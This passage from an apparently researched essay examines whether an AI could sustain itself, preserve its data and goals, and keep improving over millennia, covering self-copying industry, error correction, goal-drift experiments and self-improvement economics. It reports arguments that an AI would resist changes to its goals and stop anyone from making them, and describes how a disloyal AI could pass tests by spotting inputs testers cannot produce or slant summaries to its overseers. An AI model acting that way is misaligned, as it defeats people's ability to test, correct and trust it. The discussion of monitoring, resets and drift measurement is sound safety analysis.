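An AI on Earth would avoid some of these problems. It would have gravity, water, air and plenty of furnaces with linings already in place. It could also rebuild its machines before they wore out, whereas a probe between stars might have to wait tens of thousands of years for new material. But it would still need the long chain of suppliers that a chip factory depends on.

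One reader of Marinko's article replied that carbon and water are enough to make methane, and that the rest of making insulation is ordinary chemistry. The NASA design avoids plastic insulation by wrapping aluminium wire in thread drawn from melted basalt. Marinko accepts that glass fibre and ceramics can insulate wires, but says they are brittle and heavy, and that applying them to thin wires takes completely different processes. He also asks how to seal chips in protective cases without plastic. This looks like one of his easier questions, since manufacturers already make ceramic cases.

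Nobody had such a simple answer for the chips themselves. One reader called them by far the biggest hurdle and suggested printing circuits or building them from molecules, but expected this to take a lot of time and money. The NASA plan allowed only a few tonnes of equipment for making electronics, which was ambitious in 1980, when chips were much simpler, and is far too little for a modern chip factory.

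An AI might last longer with older kinds of chip. One reader noted that computers from the 1970s and 1980s often hold up better than later ones, and another noted that chips with thicker wiring suffer less damage from radiation in space. These chips would also be easier to make. But they would do far fewer calculations for the same energy, so an AI that switched to them to last longer would have less computing power to improve itself.

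Another reader proposed a mother factory that would travel from star to star making simpler probes, until it ran out of the parts it couldn't make. That would work for a while, but the S/(1 − c) limit would still apply.

The most general reply is that life already does this. Organisms have been copying themselves from raw materials for billions of years, through all sorts of catastrophes, without anyone supplying the parts. Closure is therefore physically possible, though perhaps in a form very unlike a machine industry. Living things consist mostly of a few common elements, build themselves in water at mild temperatures, and don't make computer chips. Most also depend on other organisms, so closure is a property of the biosphere as a whole. Life is better evidence for Cotra's microscopic self-copying machines, or for engineered organisms that do the work of machines, than for an industry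 of steel and silicon.

Marinko agrees that physics doesn't forbid self-copying machines. He thinks the question is whether they could get enough useful energy to rebuild everything faster than it wears out. By Binder's figures, an industry on Earth could do this with plenty of margin, but only if robots could do every job and all the supply chains were working from the start.

### Energy and metals over thousands of years

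An economy on Earth could not double every year for long. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After 13 doublings, the economy would use more power than the Earth absorbs from the sun. If that power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An AI that stayed on Earth would therefore spend nearly all of the following millennia maintaining an industry of roughly constant size.

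Maintenance would not take an impossible amount of energy. The NASA factory would use 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, or about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, an industry that replaced its billion tonnes of equipment every 20 years would need about 7,500 terawatt-hours a year, around a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Running the machines would take additional energy.

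But the sources of that energy would have to change. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but climate damage would limit how much an economy could burn. Solar panels that worked for 30 years would need replacing about 33,000 times in a million years. A panel usually generates as much energy as was used to make it within a few years, so the panels would produce surplus energy if their factories kept working.

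Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so even a large increase in its cost would not slow growth much in the short run. But over thousands of years, small losses of metal would add up. If an AI recycled all its metal every 20 years and lost 5% each time, half would be gone in about 270 years. If it lost only 0.1% each time, losing half would take nearly 14,000 years. To keep half for a million years, it could lose no more than about 0.0014% each time.

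Recycling on that scale is unlikely to be so efficient. But the lost metal would still be on Earth, as rust and rubbish or spread through soil and seawater. An AI with enough energy could recover some of it or mine ordinary rock. The lunar calculations are a rough guide to how much rock it would need, since the Moon's soil isn't a concentrated ore either.

If the billion-tonne industry recycled 90% of its worn-out equipment and made up the rest from rock, it would need about five million tonnes of new material a year. If it used the 18 elements in the NASA design and mined rock no richer than lunar soil, it would have to process 225 million tonnes of rock a year. Over a million years, that would amount to a layer about half a metre deep over all the land on Earth. With the 84 elements that American industry used, the layer would be about 37 metres deep.

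## Whether data and goals can be kept intact for millennia

An industry that can find enough energy and metal for a million years also has to preserve its designs and the files of the AI that runs it. Computers already copy files almost perfectly, so storage looks manageable. Preserving the AI's goals is harder, because the AI has to keep learning and may replace itself with something better.

### Keeping a file for a billion years

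Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and radiation or a faulty circuit occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a small chance p of flipping before the next repair. The chance that the majority of three copies is wrong is then about 3p², since two copies must flip and there are three possible pairs. With five copies, it is about 10p³. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an error is about 3 in a million with three copies and 1 in 100 million with five.

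Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the case for lock-in that Forethought published, has estimated how many copies a file would need to last a billion years. He assumed an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day and a computer that resets every copy to the majority value once a day. The error rate is rough, because it comes from an answer on a programmers' forum. It is probably pessimistic, because it applies to working memory, which tends to lose data more easily than long-term storage.

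| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Wrong bits to expect in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | about half of them |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | about 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

With one copy, nearly every bit would flip at least once and the file would turn into noise. Five copies would give a whole petabyte about a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or about 30,000 times the size of the description of NASA's lunar factory. The daily resets are essential, because with yearly resets five copies would leave about 13 wrong bits.

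Voting inside one machine does not protect the file if the whole machine is destroyed. Finnveden therefore proposes keeping the complete file at each of five sites. He assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its file, or about one loss every three years, and that the other sites replace it within a day. The file then disappears only if all five sites fail on the same day. The chance of avoiding that for a billion years is about 99.96%, and over a million years the chance of losing anything would be less than one in a million. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

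Storing everything 25 times would be a heavy burden for an AI with competitors, but only a few crucial files, such as the minds that make its main decisions, would need this much protection. Cleverer codes than simple repetition would also need less storage. Forethought cites the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that lengthening a long enough message by a fixed factor can make its error rate as low as the sender wants.

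### Computing with parts that make mistakes

An AI also has to run, and the circuits that count the votes can make mistakes too. John von Neumann studied this problem in 1952. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that circuits could carry out long chains of computation with noisy components because animal brains do. He used a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice.

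Suppose the gate itself makes a mistake with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability p. The output is then wrong with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If ε is 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however many layers of gates the signal passes through. If ε is above 1/6, the error rate climbs towards 50%, and the output eventually has nothing to do with the input. Reliable computing is therefore possible only below a threshold, and near the threshold it requires a lot of redundancy. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) mentions a comparison in which parts that failed 1% of the time needed about 1,000-fold redundancy, though real chips fail far less often than that.

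Below the threshold, the cost grows very slowly with the length of the computation, because each extra repetition multiplies the error rate by a fraction. If an operation repeated n times fails with probability e^(−cn), where c depends on the quality of the parts, then w operations will produce about we^(−cn) failures. To keep that number down to some small target δ, the AI needs

n = ln(w/δ)/c.

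Running for a million years instead of a thousand means a thousand times as many operations. If w/δ was 10³⁰ for the shorter run, it is 10³³ for the longer one, and n rises by only a tenth. Forethought notes that the total work is proportional to w log(w), which is feasible even for enormous computations.

### What the calculation assumes

All of these results hold only if errors are independent. That assumption is reasonable for cosmic rays that hit single bits, but not for a meteor that hits a whole computer or a faulty update that all five sites install on the same day. If an event that destroyed every site at once happened on average once in a billion years, the chance of losing the file within a billion years would be 63%, and adding copies at the same sites would not reduce it.

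Forethought replies that such large faults are rare and tend to be noticeable, since a dropped computer or a crashed system attracts attention, unlike a single flipped bit. This is convincing for accidents at single sites, but less so for software that every site shares, because a bug could cause damage everywhere before it was detected.

The calculation also requires a working industry, because Finnveden assumes that the computers have electricity and that new hardware arrives before the old hardware fails. If a hard drive sits in a vault until the whole drive loses its magnetism, voting can't recover the data. The files can therefore last only as long as the machines can keep making working replacements.

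### Whether machines get worse as they copy themselves

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a line of self-copying machines would gradually deteriorate even if their software stayed perfect. Kowald, who studies ageing, takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so ribosomes that make too many mistakes will build faulty ribosomes, which make even more. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level.

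A factory that makes its own tools might have the same problem, since it will cut, weld and solder a little less accurately than the plans require. Kowald illustrates this with a model of self-replicating probes. Let S be how well a probe works, starting from 1, and let q be the fraction of this that each generation keeps. After n generations,

S(n) = qⁿ.

Worse probes take longer to copy themselves, and below some level S_d they cannot do it at all. The time to make a copy is

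T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d),

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, that copying stops at 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. This gives q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425. The line dies out after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They never get as far as 225 light years, which perfect copies would reach in 45,000 years.

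With the same 5% loss per generation, an industry on Earth that rebuilt itself every 20 years would stop after about 900 years. To last a million years, or 50,000 generations, it could lose no more than about 0.005% each time.

However, the conclusion is built into the model, because any q below 1 leads to collapse sooner or later. Kowald calls it a toy model and accepts that a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe is possible in principle. He mainly argues that nobody would build one. Higher accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and more equipment, which all slow copying. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars than probes that can reproduce for ever.

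This reasoning does not apply well to an AI that is trying to last, because it would be building for its own future. It might still apply to an AI that inherited machines from builders in a hurry, or to one whose rivals copied themselves faster.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* gives an earlier reason to expect accurate copying. Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy would take roughly 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Evolution achieved this without planning, so engineers should be able to do better. If about half of people develop cancer, fewer than one cell division in 10¹⁶ leads to it. To make a trillion copies without producing a successful mutant probe, the rate would need to stay below one in a hundred trillion, which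 is a much looser limit. But the comparison is mainly about copying information correctly, and Kowald's probes fail even though their information is intact.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, answers Kowald directly. He says that probes will go on spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail, that error-correcting codes can protect their plans, and that precise measurement and calibration can protect their parts. He cites sources for these claims but does not model them. The replication argument holds if failures are random. If a tenth of new factories don't work and each working one builds two more, the number of factories still grows. But in Kowald's model the whole line deteriorates together, so faster copying only brings the end sooner. Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations to prevent harmful mutations,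 but a strict limit would itself end the line.

### Checking a plan and measuring a part

A machine can check a digital plan for accidental changes by calculating a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file, and comparing it with the one stored alongside the file. If the plan has changed by accident, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and the machine can fetch another copy.

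No such test exists for a motor shaft. A gauge may show that the shaft is three thousandths of a millimetre too wide, but the gauge might have worn down too. If the factory makes new gauges by copying old ones, their errors can build up. Let e be the error in one generation of tools, b the new error that each generation adds, and a the share of the old error that it inherits. Then

e(n + 1) = a·e(n) + b.

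If a is less than 1, the error settles over the generations at b/(1 − a), which is two micrometres when a = 0.5 and b = 1 micrometre. If a is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. So to avoid Kowald's catastrophe, the factory needs to measure its work against something other than its parent's tools.

Human industry has already found ways to keep measurement standards and tools accurate. From 1889 to 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram, and over a century its mass and those of its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms. Scientists now define the kilogram through constants of nature, which do not wear out. An AI could store the instructions for recreating such a standard in a file and protect them with error correction, as it would its other data. Rough tools can also make more accurate ones. A machinist can make three flat surfaces without a flat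 one to start from by grinding three metal plates against one another in alternating pairs.

An AI would still have to build the measuring instruments, and a chip factory has thousands of properties to control, such as the purity of its chemicals. Nobody has shown that a complete industry could keep all of them within limits without outside help. But nothing in Kowald's argument suggests this would be impossible for an AI willing to devote enough resources to measurement.

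### Why an AI would try to keep its goals

Perfect storage cannot stop an AI's goals from shifting as it learns, but the AI would have a reason to prevent this. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, for example, would judge any change of goal by its present one. It would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would refuse and try to stop anyone else from making the change.

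Omohundro allows for exceptions, and one may be an AI that faces blackmail. It might change its goals so that it would rather suffer any threatened harm than give in, and make sure that potential blackmailers know. The change would serve its original goal, but the AI might be stuck with the altered one long after the last blackmailer had gone.

By this argument, an AI has a motive to preserve its goals, but it may still fail to do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, notes that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. An AI could protect its goals by storing them safely if they sat in one file, separate from its other knowledge, but if they are spread through its learned habits, it cannot easily tell which habits it must not change.

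Even a goal stored in a separate file would need interpreting. Forethought thinks this is especially difficult when the concepts that define the goal change their meaning, and links the problem to what Peter de Blanc called ontological crises in 2011. Suppose eighteenth-century engineers had built an AI to conserve caloric, the invisible fluid that many scientists then believed heat to be. Once the AI discovered that caloric didn't exist, the same stored instruction might have led it to conserve energy, keep things warm, or do nothing. An AI that studied physics and minds for thousands of years might go through many such crises, and a goal like "protect people" could prove as hard to translate as one about caloric.

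### Trusting a successor

An AI that redesigns itself by building a replacement must also work out whether the replacement will pursue the same goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 for agents that act only when they can prove that the action is safe. Such an agent cannot check every future decision of its successor in advance. One way to approve the successor would be to reason that it will also act only on proofs, and that whatever it proves must be true.

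If the successor uses the same axioms, this reasoning fails. Call the axioms T. The agent would need T to prove, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, T can prove this only when it can already prove φ itself. If T proved it for every φ, T would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, or even to its own future self. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if this continued, each generation could prove less than the one before.

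Researchers have found several ways round this "Löbian obstacle". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an endless line of agents approve their successors and their powers of proof never fall below a fixed level. It also suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) would keep their properties from one version to the next.

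The obstacle may also matter less for the kind of AI that companies build. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning, and that a proof about the real world is only as good as the probabilities it assumes. A language model acts without first proving anything, so Löb's theorem would not stop it from building a successor, but it would have no guarantee that the successor shared its goals.

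The cases above concern a successor that reasons much like its predecessor. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent. An AI that kept improving would face that version each time it built a successor.

### Resets, votes and older judges

To guard against drift, Forethought suggests giving the most power to the AIs that have changed least. An institution could consult a stored copy of its original AI, explaining only what the copy needed to know. Because the explanation might sway the answer, the institution would start many copies, present the arguments to each in a different order, and let the copies discuss the result. If the answers depended on the order, the institution would know that something other than its original values was influencing the answers.

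Voting among copies can protect an AI's goals, as it can protect stored bits, only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent. If 11 copies each have a 10% chance of being misled, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 decisions. But copies of the same AI have the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may mislead all 11. Forethought suggests that a cautious institution could train simple AIs to recognise such arguments and keep the other AIs from seeing them. The institution could also choose a safe but second-best option whenever its judges could not agree.

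Regular resets would suit most everyday work. An AI engineer that needed months of experience could keep its memories, while less experienced copies approved each of its designs. The institution could include simulated emergencies in its tests and use transparency tools to look for disloyal plans in the AIs' internal workings.

Tests could still miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, and would then know that it was not being tested. Forethought proposes supervising any AI that meets such an unprecedented input, or relying on the transparency tools.

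A more basic weakness is that an old version may be unable to judge a much more capable one. Suppose after 10,000 years the newest AI proposes a design that the original cannot follow. The original could reject whatever it did not understand, but that would stop improvement, or it could rely on a summary, which a disloyal AI could slant. Forethought suggests moving in small steps, so that each new AI is only slightly stronger than its testers, and giving several testers more computing power to check each decision. It only hopes this would work, and notes that the problem would not arise if the institution never improved its AI.

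Small changes between versions can also add up, as errors do when each gauge is copied from the last. If each version kept 99.9% of its predecessor's values, comparing the two would show almost no change. Yet only 37% of the original values would be left after 1,000 versions, and less than 1% after 5,000. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, therefore measures each version's drift from the first model. This catches slow changes, but the first model has to remain a useful standard. A kilogram defined by constants of nature will mean the same thing in 10,000 years, but it is much less clear how the first model would have answered questions about a technology it never encountered.

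Resetting an AI to a saved version could also weaken it. Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent unwanted lock-in, agrees with Forethought that digital storage could preserve values more or less perfectly. But it proposes forced restarts to break an AI's hold on power, because the restarted AI's goals would no longer fit the state of the world. Forethought, however, wants to use resets to make an institution more stable. The effect may depend on how much the world has changed since the version was saved, and on whether the AI has rivals ready to take advantage.

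### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents stick to a goal, though so far over hours at most. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed each model towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that the model invested according to its assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

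With plain instructions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them firmly that this was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift. The firm instruction was less effective when the model first had to pursue one goal as a means and then return to the other. In that test, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment in 240 runs, some of them after 64 steps with the temporary goal. The models were more likely to leave old investments unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

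Drift seemed to come mainly from imitating earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they filled that phase with examples of the model giving nonsense replies, drift rose as the examples accumulated. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift less, but they can pick up drift from weaker ones. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 also did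 so consistently in the longest test with a change of goal. This is the most relevant result for an AI that passes its memories to its successors, because it shows that a record of past behaviour can sometimes outweigh a written goal that is still intact.

Written goals do help an agent keep to its plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent that kept its commitments in a separate store while it played a game for hundreds of moves. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, and the rate of abandonment rose to 100% without it. But the test covered only one game, with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store gave no usable result.

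*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes how an agent can lose a goal when its history becomes too long and it replaces that history with a summary. The summary may omit a safety rule that has not come up recently, and error correction would then preserve the faulty summary exactly. The survey also reports tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered.

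Agents that rewrite their own memories and tools come closer to self-improvement. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training may be shallow enough for such changes to erode it. *SEABench* (2026) objects that this earlier work compared average safety before and after the changes but did not show that self-modification caused the individual failures.

These experiments are little evidence about what would happen over a thousand years, let alone a million. Thirty quarters of simulated trading represent seven and a half years, but a model can complete them in an afternoon. In the fund experiments, the goals came from written instructions, not from training, and the models' own files did not change. Even 240 runs without a misaligned purchase are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1.2% per run. An AI that did one such run a day for a million years would do 365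 million runs, and would need a failure rate of about one in 500 million to have an even chance of never failing. With regular resets, it could tolerate many more failures if they did not spread to its successors. The experiments do show that drift can happen while every stored bit is correct, and that the wording of a goal and the records an AI inherits can both affect it.

### The choice between staying the same and improving

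An AI could avoid most of these problems by not changing, but it might then never be able to leave Earth. Forethought describes one institution that refuses to study new philosophical ideas, and another that also stops developing technology so that it never faces a situation its founders did not consider.

For an AI that does want to improve, the number of redesigns matters more than the number of years. If each redesign has a chance u of changing the AI's goals without anybody noticing, the chance that the original goals survive m redesigns is

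(1 − u)^m.

If each redesign has a 0.1% chance (u) of losing the AI's goals, the goals have an even chance of surviving 693 redesigns. That many redesigns would take 693 years for an AI that redesigned itself every year, and 693,000 years for one that did so every thousand years. To have even odds of keeping its goals through a million years of yearly redesigns, an AI would need to reduce u to about 0.00007%.

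The AI could also try to improve its tools without changing the part that judges its goals. That part would then depend more and more on explanations from systems more capable than itself, so this approach might only delay the problem.

How much risk an AI would accept depends on what it wants. Somebody asked Finnveden whether an institution without rivals might tolerate some drift in return for, say, ten times as much usable storage. He thought that one with modest aims would have more than enough resources to be careful. Because most resources are in space, one with unlimited aims would want its goals to stay the same until it could get there. An institution that cared much less about the distant future might decide that the precautions were not worth the resources they used. Finnveden also suggested that stability could help an institution compete with rivals, just as avoiding cancer helps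 an animal, because random errors might split the institution into quarrelling factions.

The choice would be easier if improvement eventually ended. An AI that needed only 1,000 redesigns to reach technological maturity would have about a 90% chance of keeping its goals if u were 0.01%. It could then stop redesigning itself and concentrate on maintenance. Most of the danger to its goals would come while it was improving, however long the AI lasted afterwards.

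## How long an AI could keep improving

Whether an AI would ever finish redesigning itself depends on what it is improving. It can find algorithms that do the same job with less computing, design hardware that does more calculations per joule of energy, or build more chips and more power stations to run them. It can also learn more about the world and subjects such as mathematics.

Researchers often combine algorithms and hardware into a single measure called effective compute. If a new training method halves the computing a job needs, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the AI had twice as many chips. Knowledge has no comparable measure, which is one reason people disagree about whether an AI could run out of things to improve.

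### When improvement speeds up and when it fades

Earlier research can make the next step easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of an AI's algorithms, so that A doubles when it takes half as much computing to train an equally capable AI. Let R be the amount of research effort. In a simple version of the model, A improves at the rate

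dA/dt = cR^λ A^φ.

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders. If R stays the same and φ is below 1, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so people have kept progress steady only by putting in more and more effort.

An AI that did its own research could supply the extra effort, because better algorithms would make it a better researcher. If R grows in proportion to A^k, the equation becomes

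dA/dt = cA^E, where E = φ + λk.

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If E is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so improvement slows but never stops. If E is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If E is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress speeds up without any more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. In Chalmers's burst, E is 2, so every doubling takes half as long as the last.

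### How far better software could go

Real algorithms presumably can't become more efficient forever, although the equation sets no limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the limit by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 calculations. If the calculations are equally useful, people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6 would.

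The brain is probably not the limit either, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that an AI could beat the brain's efficiency by a factor of between 10^4 and 10^10. This brings the total room for improvement to between 10^9 and 10^15. The middle of that range is 10^12, or about 40 doublings.

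These numbers rest on little more than informed guesses. The estimate for gains beyond the brain came from interviewing various people about what might be possible and having others review the answers. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the paper's author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the model.

The table shows how long 40 doublings would take if the first took a year.

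| E | Each doubling, compared with the last | First 10 doublings | All 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 1,700 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

An AI that is bad at improving itself could keep improving for far longer than one that is good at it. With E at 0.5, software would still be getting better after two million years, but the last doubling alone would take about 740,000 years. With E at 1.5, the AI would use up all the room for improvement within a few years.

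### What AI contributes to AI research in 2026

AI companies now publish some figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's staff wrote all the company's code themselves until 2023, then began pasting in short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude models now write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

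More code does not necessarily mean better research. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to coding agents rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A chart from an OpenAI report, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's use of these agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. This spending suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure how much the agents speed up research.

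To find out whether all this amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. The second, u, is how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The third, s, is how many points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient. Progress accelerates by itself if

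r × u × s > 1.

They take r to be 1, because efficiency and inputs had both been roughly tripling every year, and they take s to be 6.5. So u has to be above about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of u is lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% a point. That makes the feedback about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

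The answer could easily change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was only twofold, u would be about 4%. But they also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, so a u of 9% would be enough. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

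### Why an acceleration might not last

Even if E rose above 1, it might not stay there. If training an AI involves two equally expensive steps, and AI researchers can make one almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost will halve and then stop falling. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect bursts of growth that fade unless AI also gets better at the steps that hold it back.

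Shortages of data or of chips for experiments could have the same effect. Better algorithms have tended to help most when developers trained larger models, so they may help an AI less if it cannot get more chips. If the builders died suddenly, an AI that had to rely on salvage might reach this limit long before it had used all 40 doublings.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a spurt ends. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

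R_AI = χa/σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this increase that reaches the next AI, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. But if there is a fixed limit to what the current approach can achieve, σ grows without bound as the AI nears it, and R_AI falls towards zero.

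In Burtsev's example without feedback, AI takes 24 years to get halfway to the frontier and another 72 to get four-fifths of the way. With the strongest feedback he tries, it gets halfway in 4.5 years and four-fifths of the way less than six months later. By his formula, though, even this AI would stop accelerating about 87% of the way to the frontier. He chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to make predictions.

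A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier outwards and start another burst of improvement. An AI might therefore improve over thousands of years in short bursts, with long plateaus while it searched for the next breakthrough. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs there are to find. Burtsev treats hardware and power as a separate limit, because an AI might discover how to build a more capable successor long before it had the chips to run one.

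### The physical limits of computing

Better chips have a limit that physicists understand well. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The laws of physics don't let the difference between the two cases simply vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

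Forethought assumes that a typical AI calculation erases about ten bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or between 21 and 22 doublings, before reaching the limit. The present way of making chips might provide a factor of 200 of that improvement. If efficiency doubled every three years, chips would reach the limit in about 65 years.

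An AI could partly avoid the limit by not erasing anything. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle run any program reversibly, so that every step could be undone. But the AI would still have to correct errors. Each time it repaired a flipped bit, the repair would leave a record of the fault, which the AI would eventually have to erase to make room for more.

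A second limit concerns speed. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*, used a result from quantum mechanics according to which the energy in a system determines how quickly it can change from one distinct state to another. If all the energy in a mass m went into computing, the greatest possible number of operations per second would be

2mc²/(πħ),

where c is now the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram, this comes to about 5 × 10⁵⁰. The computer would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody has any idea how to build it.

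An AI chip today does around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Getting from there to Lloyd's limit would take about 119 doublings, or less than 240 years at one doubling every two years. Although the limit is far beyond present technology, an AI improving steadily at that rate would reach it well before a thousand years had passed.

### How long energy use could grow

When better chips are no longer possible, an AI can still build more of them. It would then need more power, and energy use has a long way to grow. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶. The ratio is 1.9 × 10¹³, and

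log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44,

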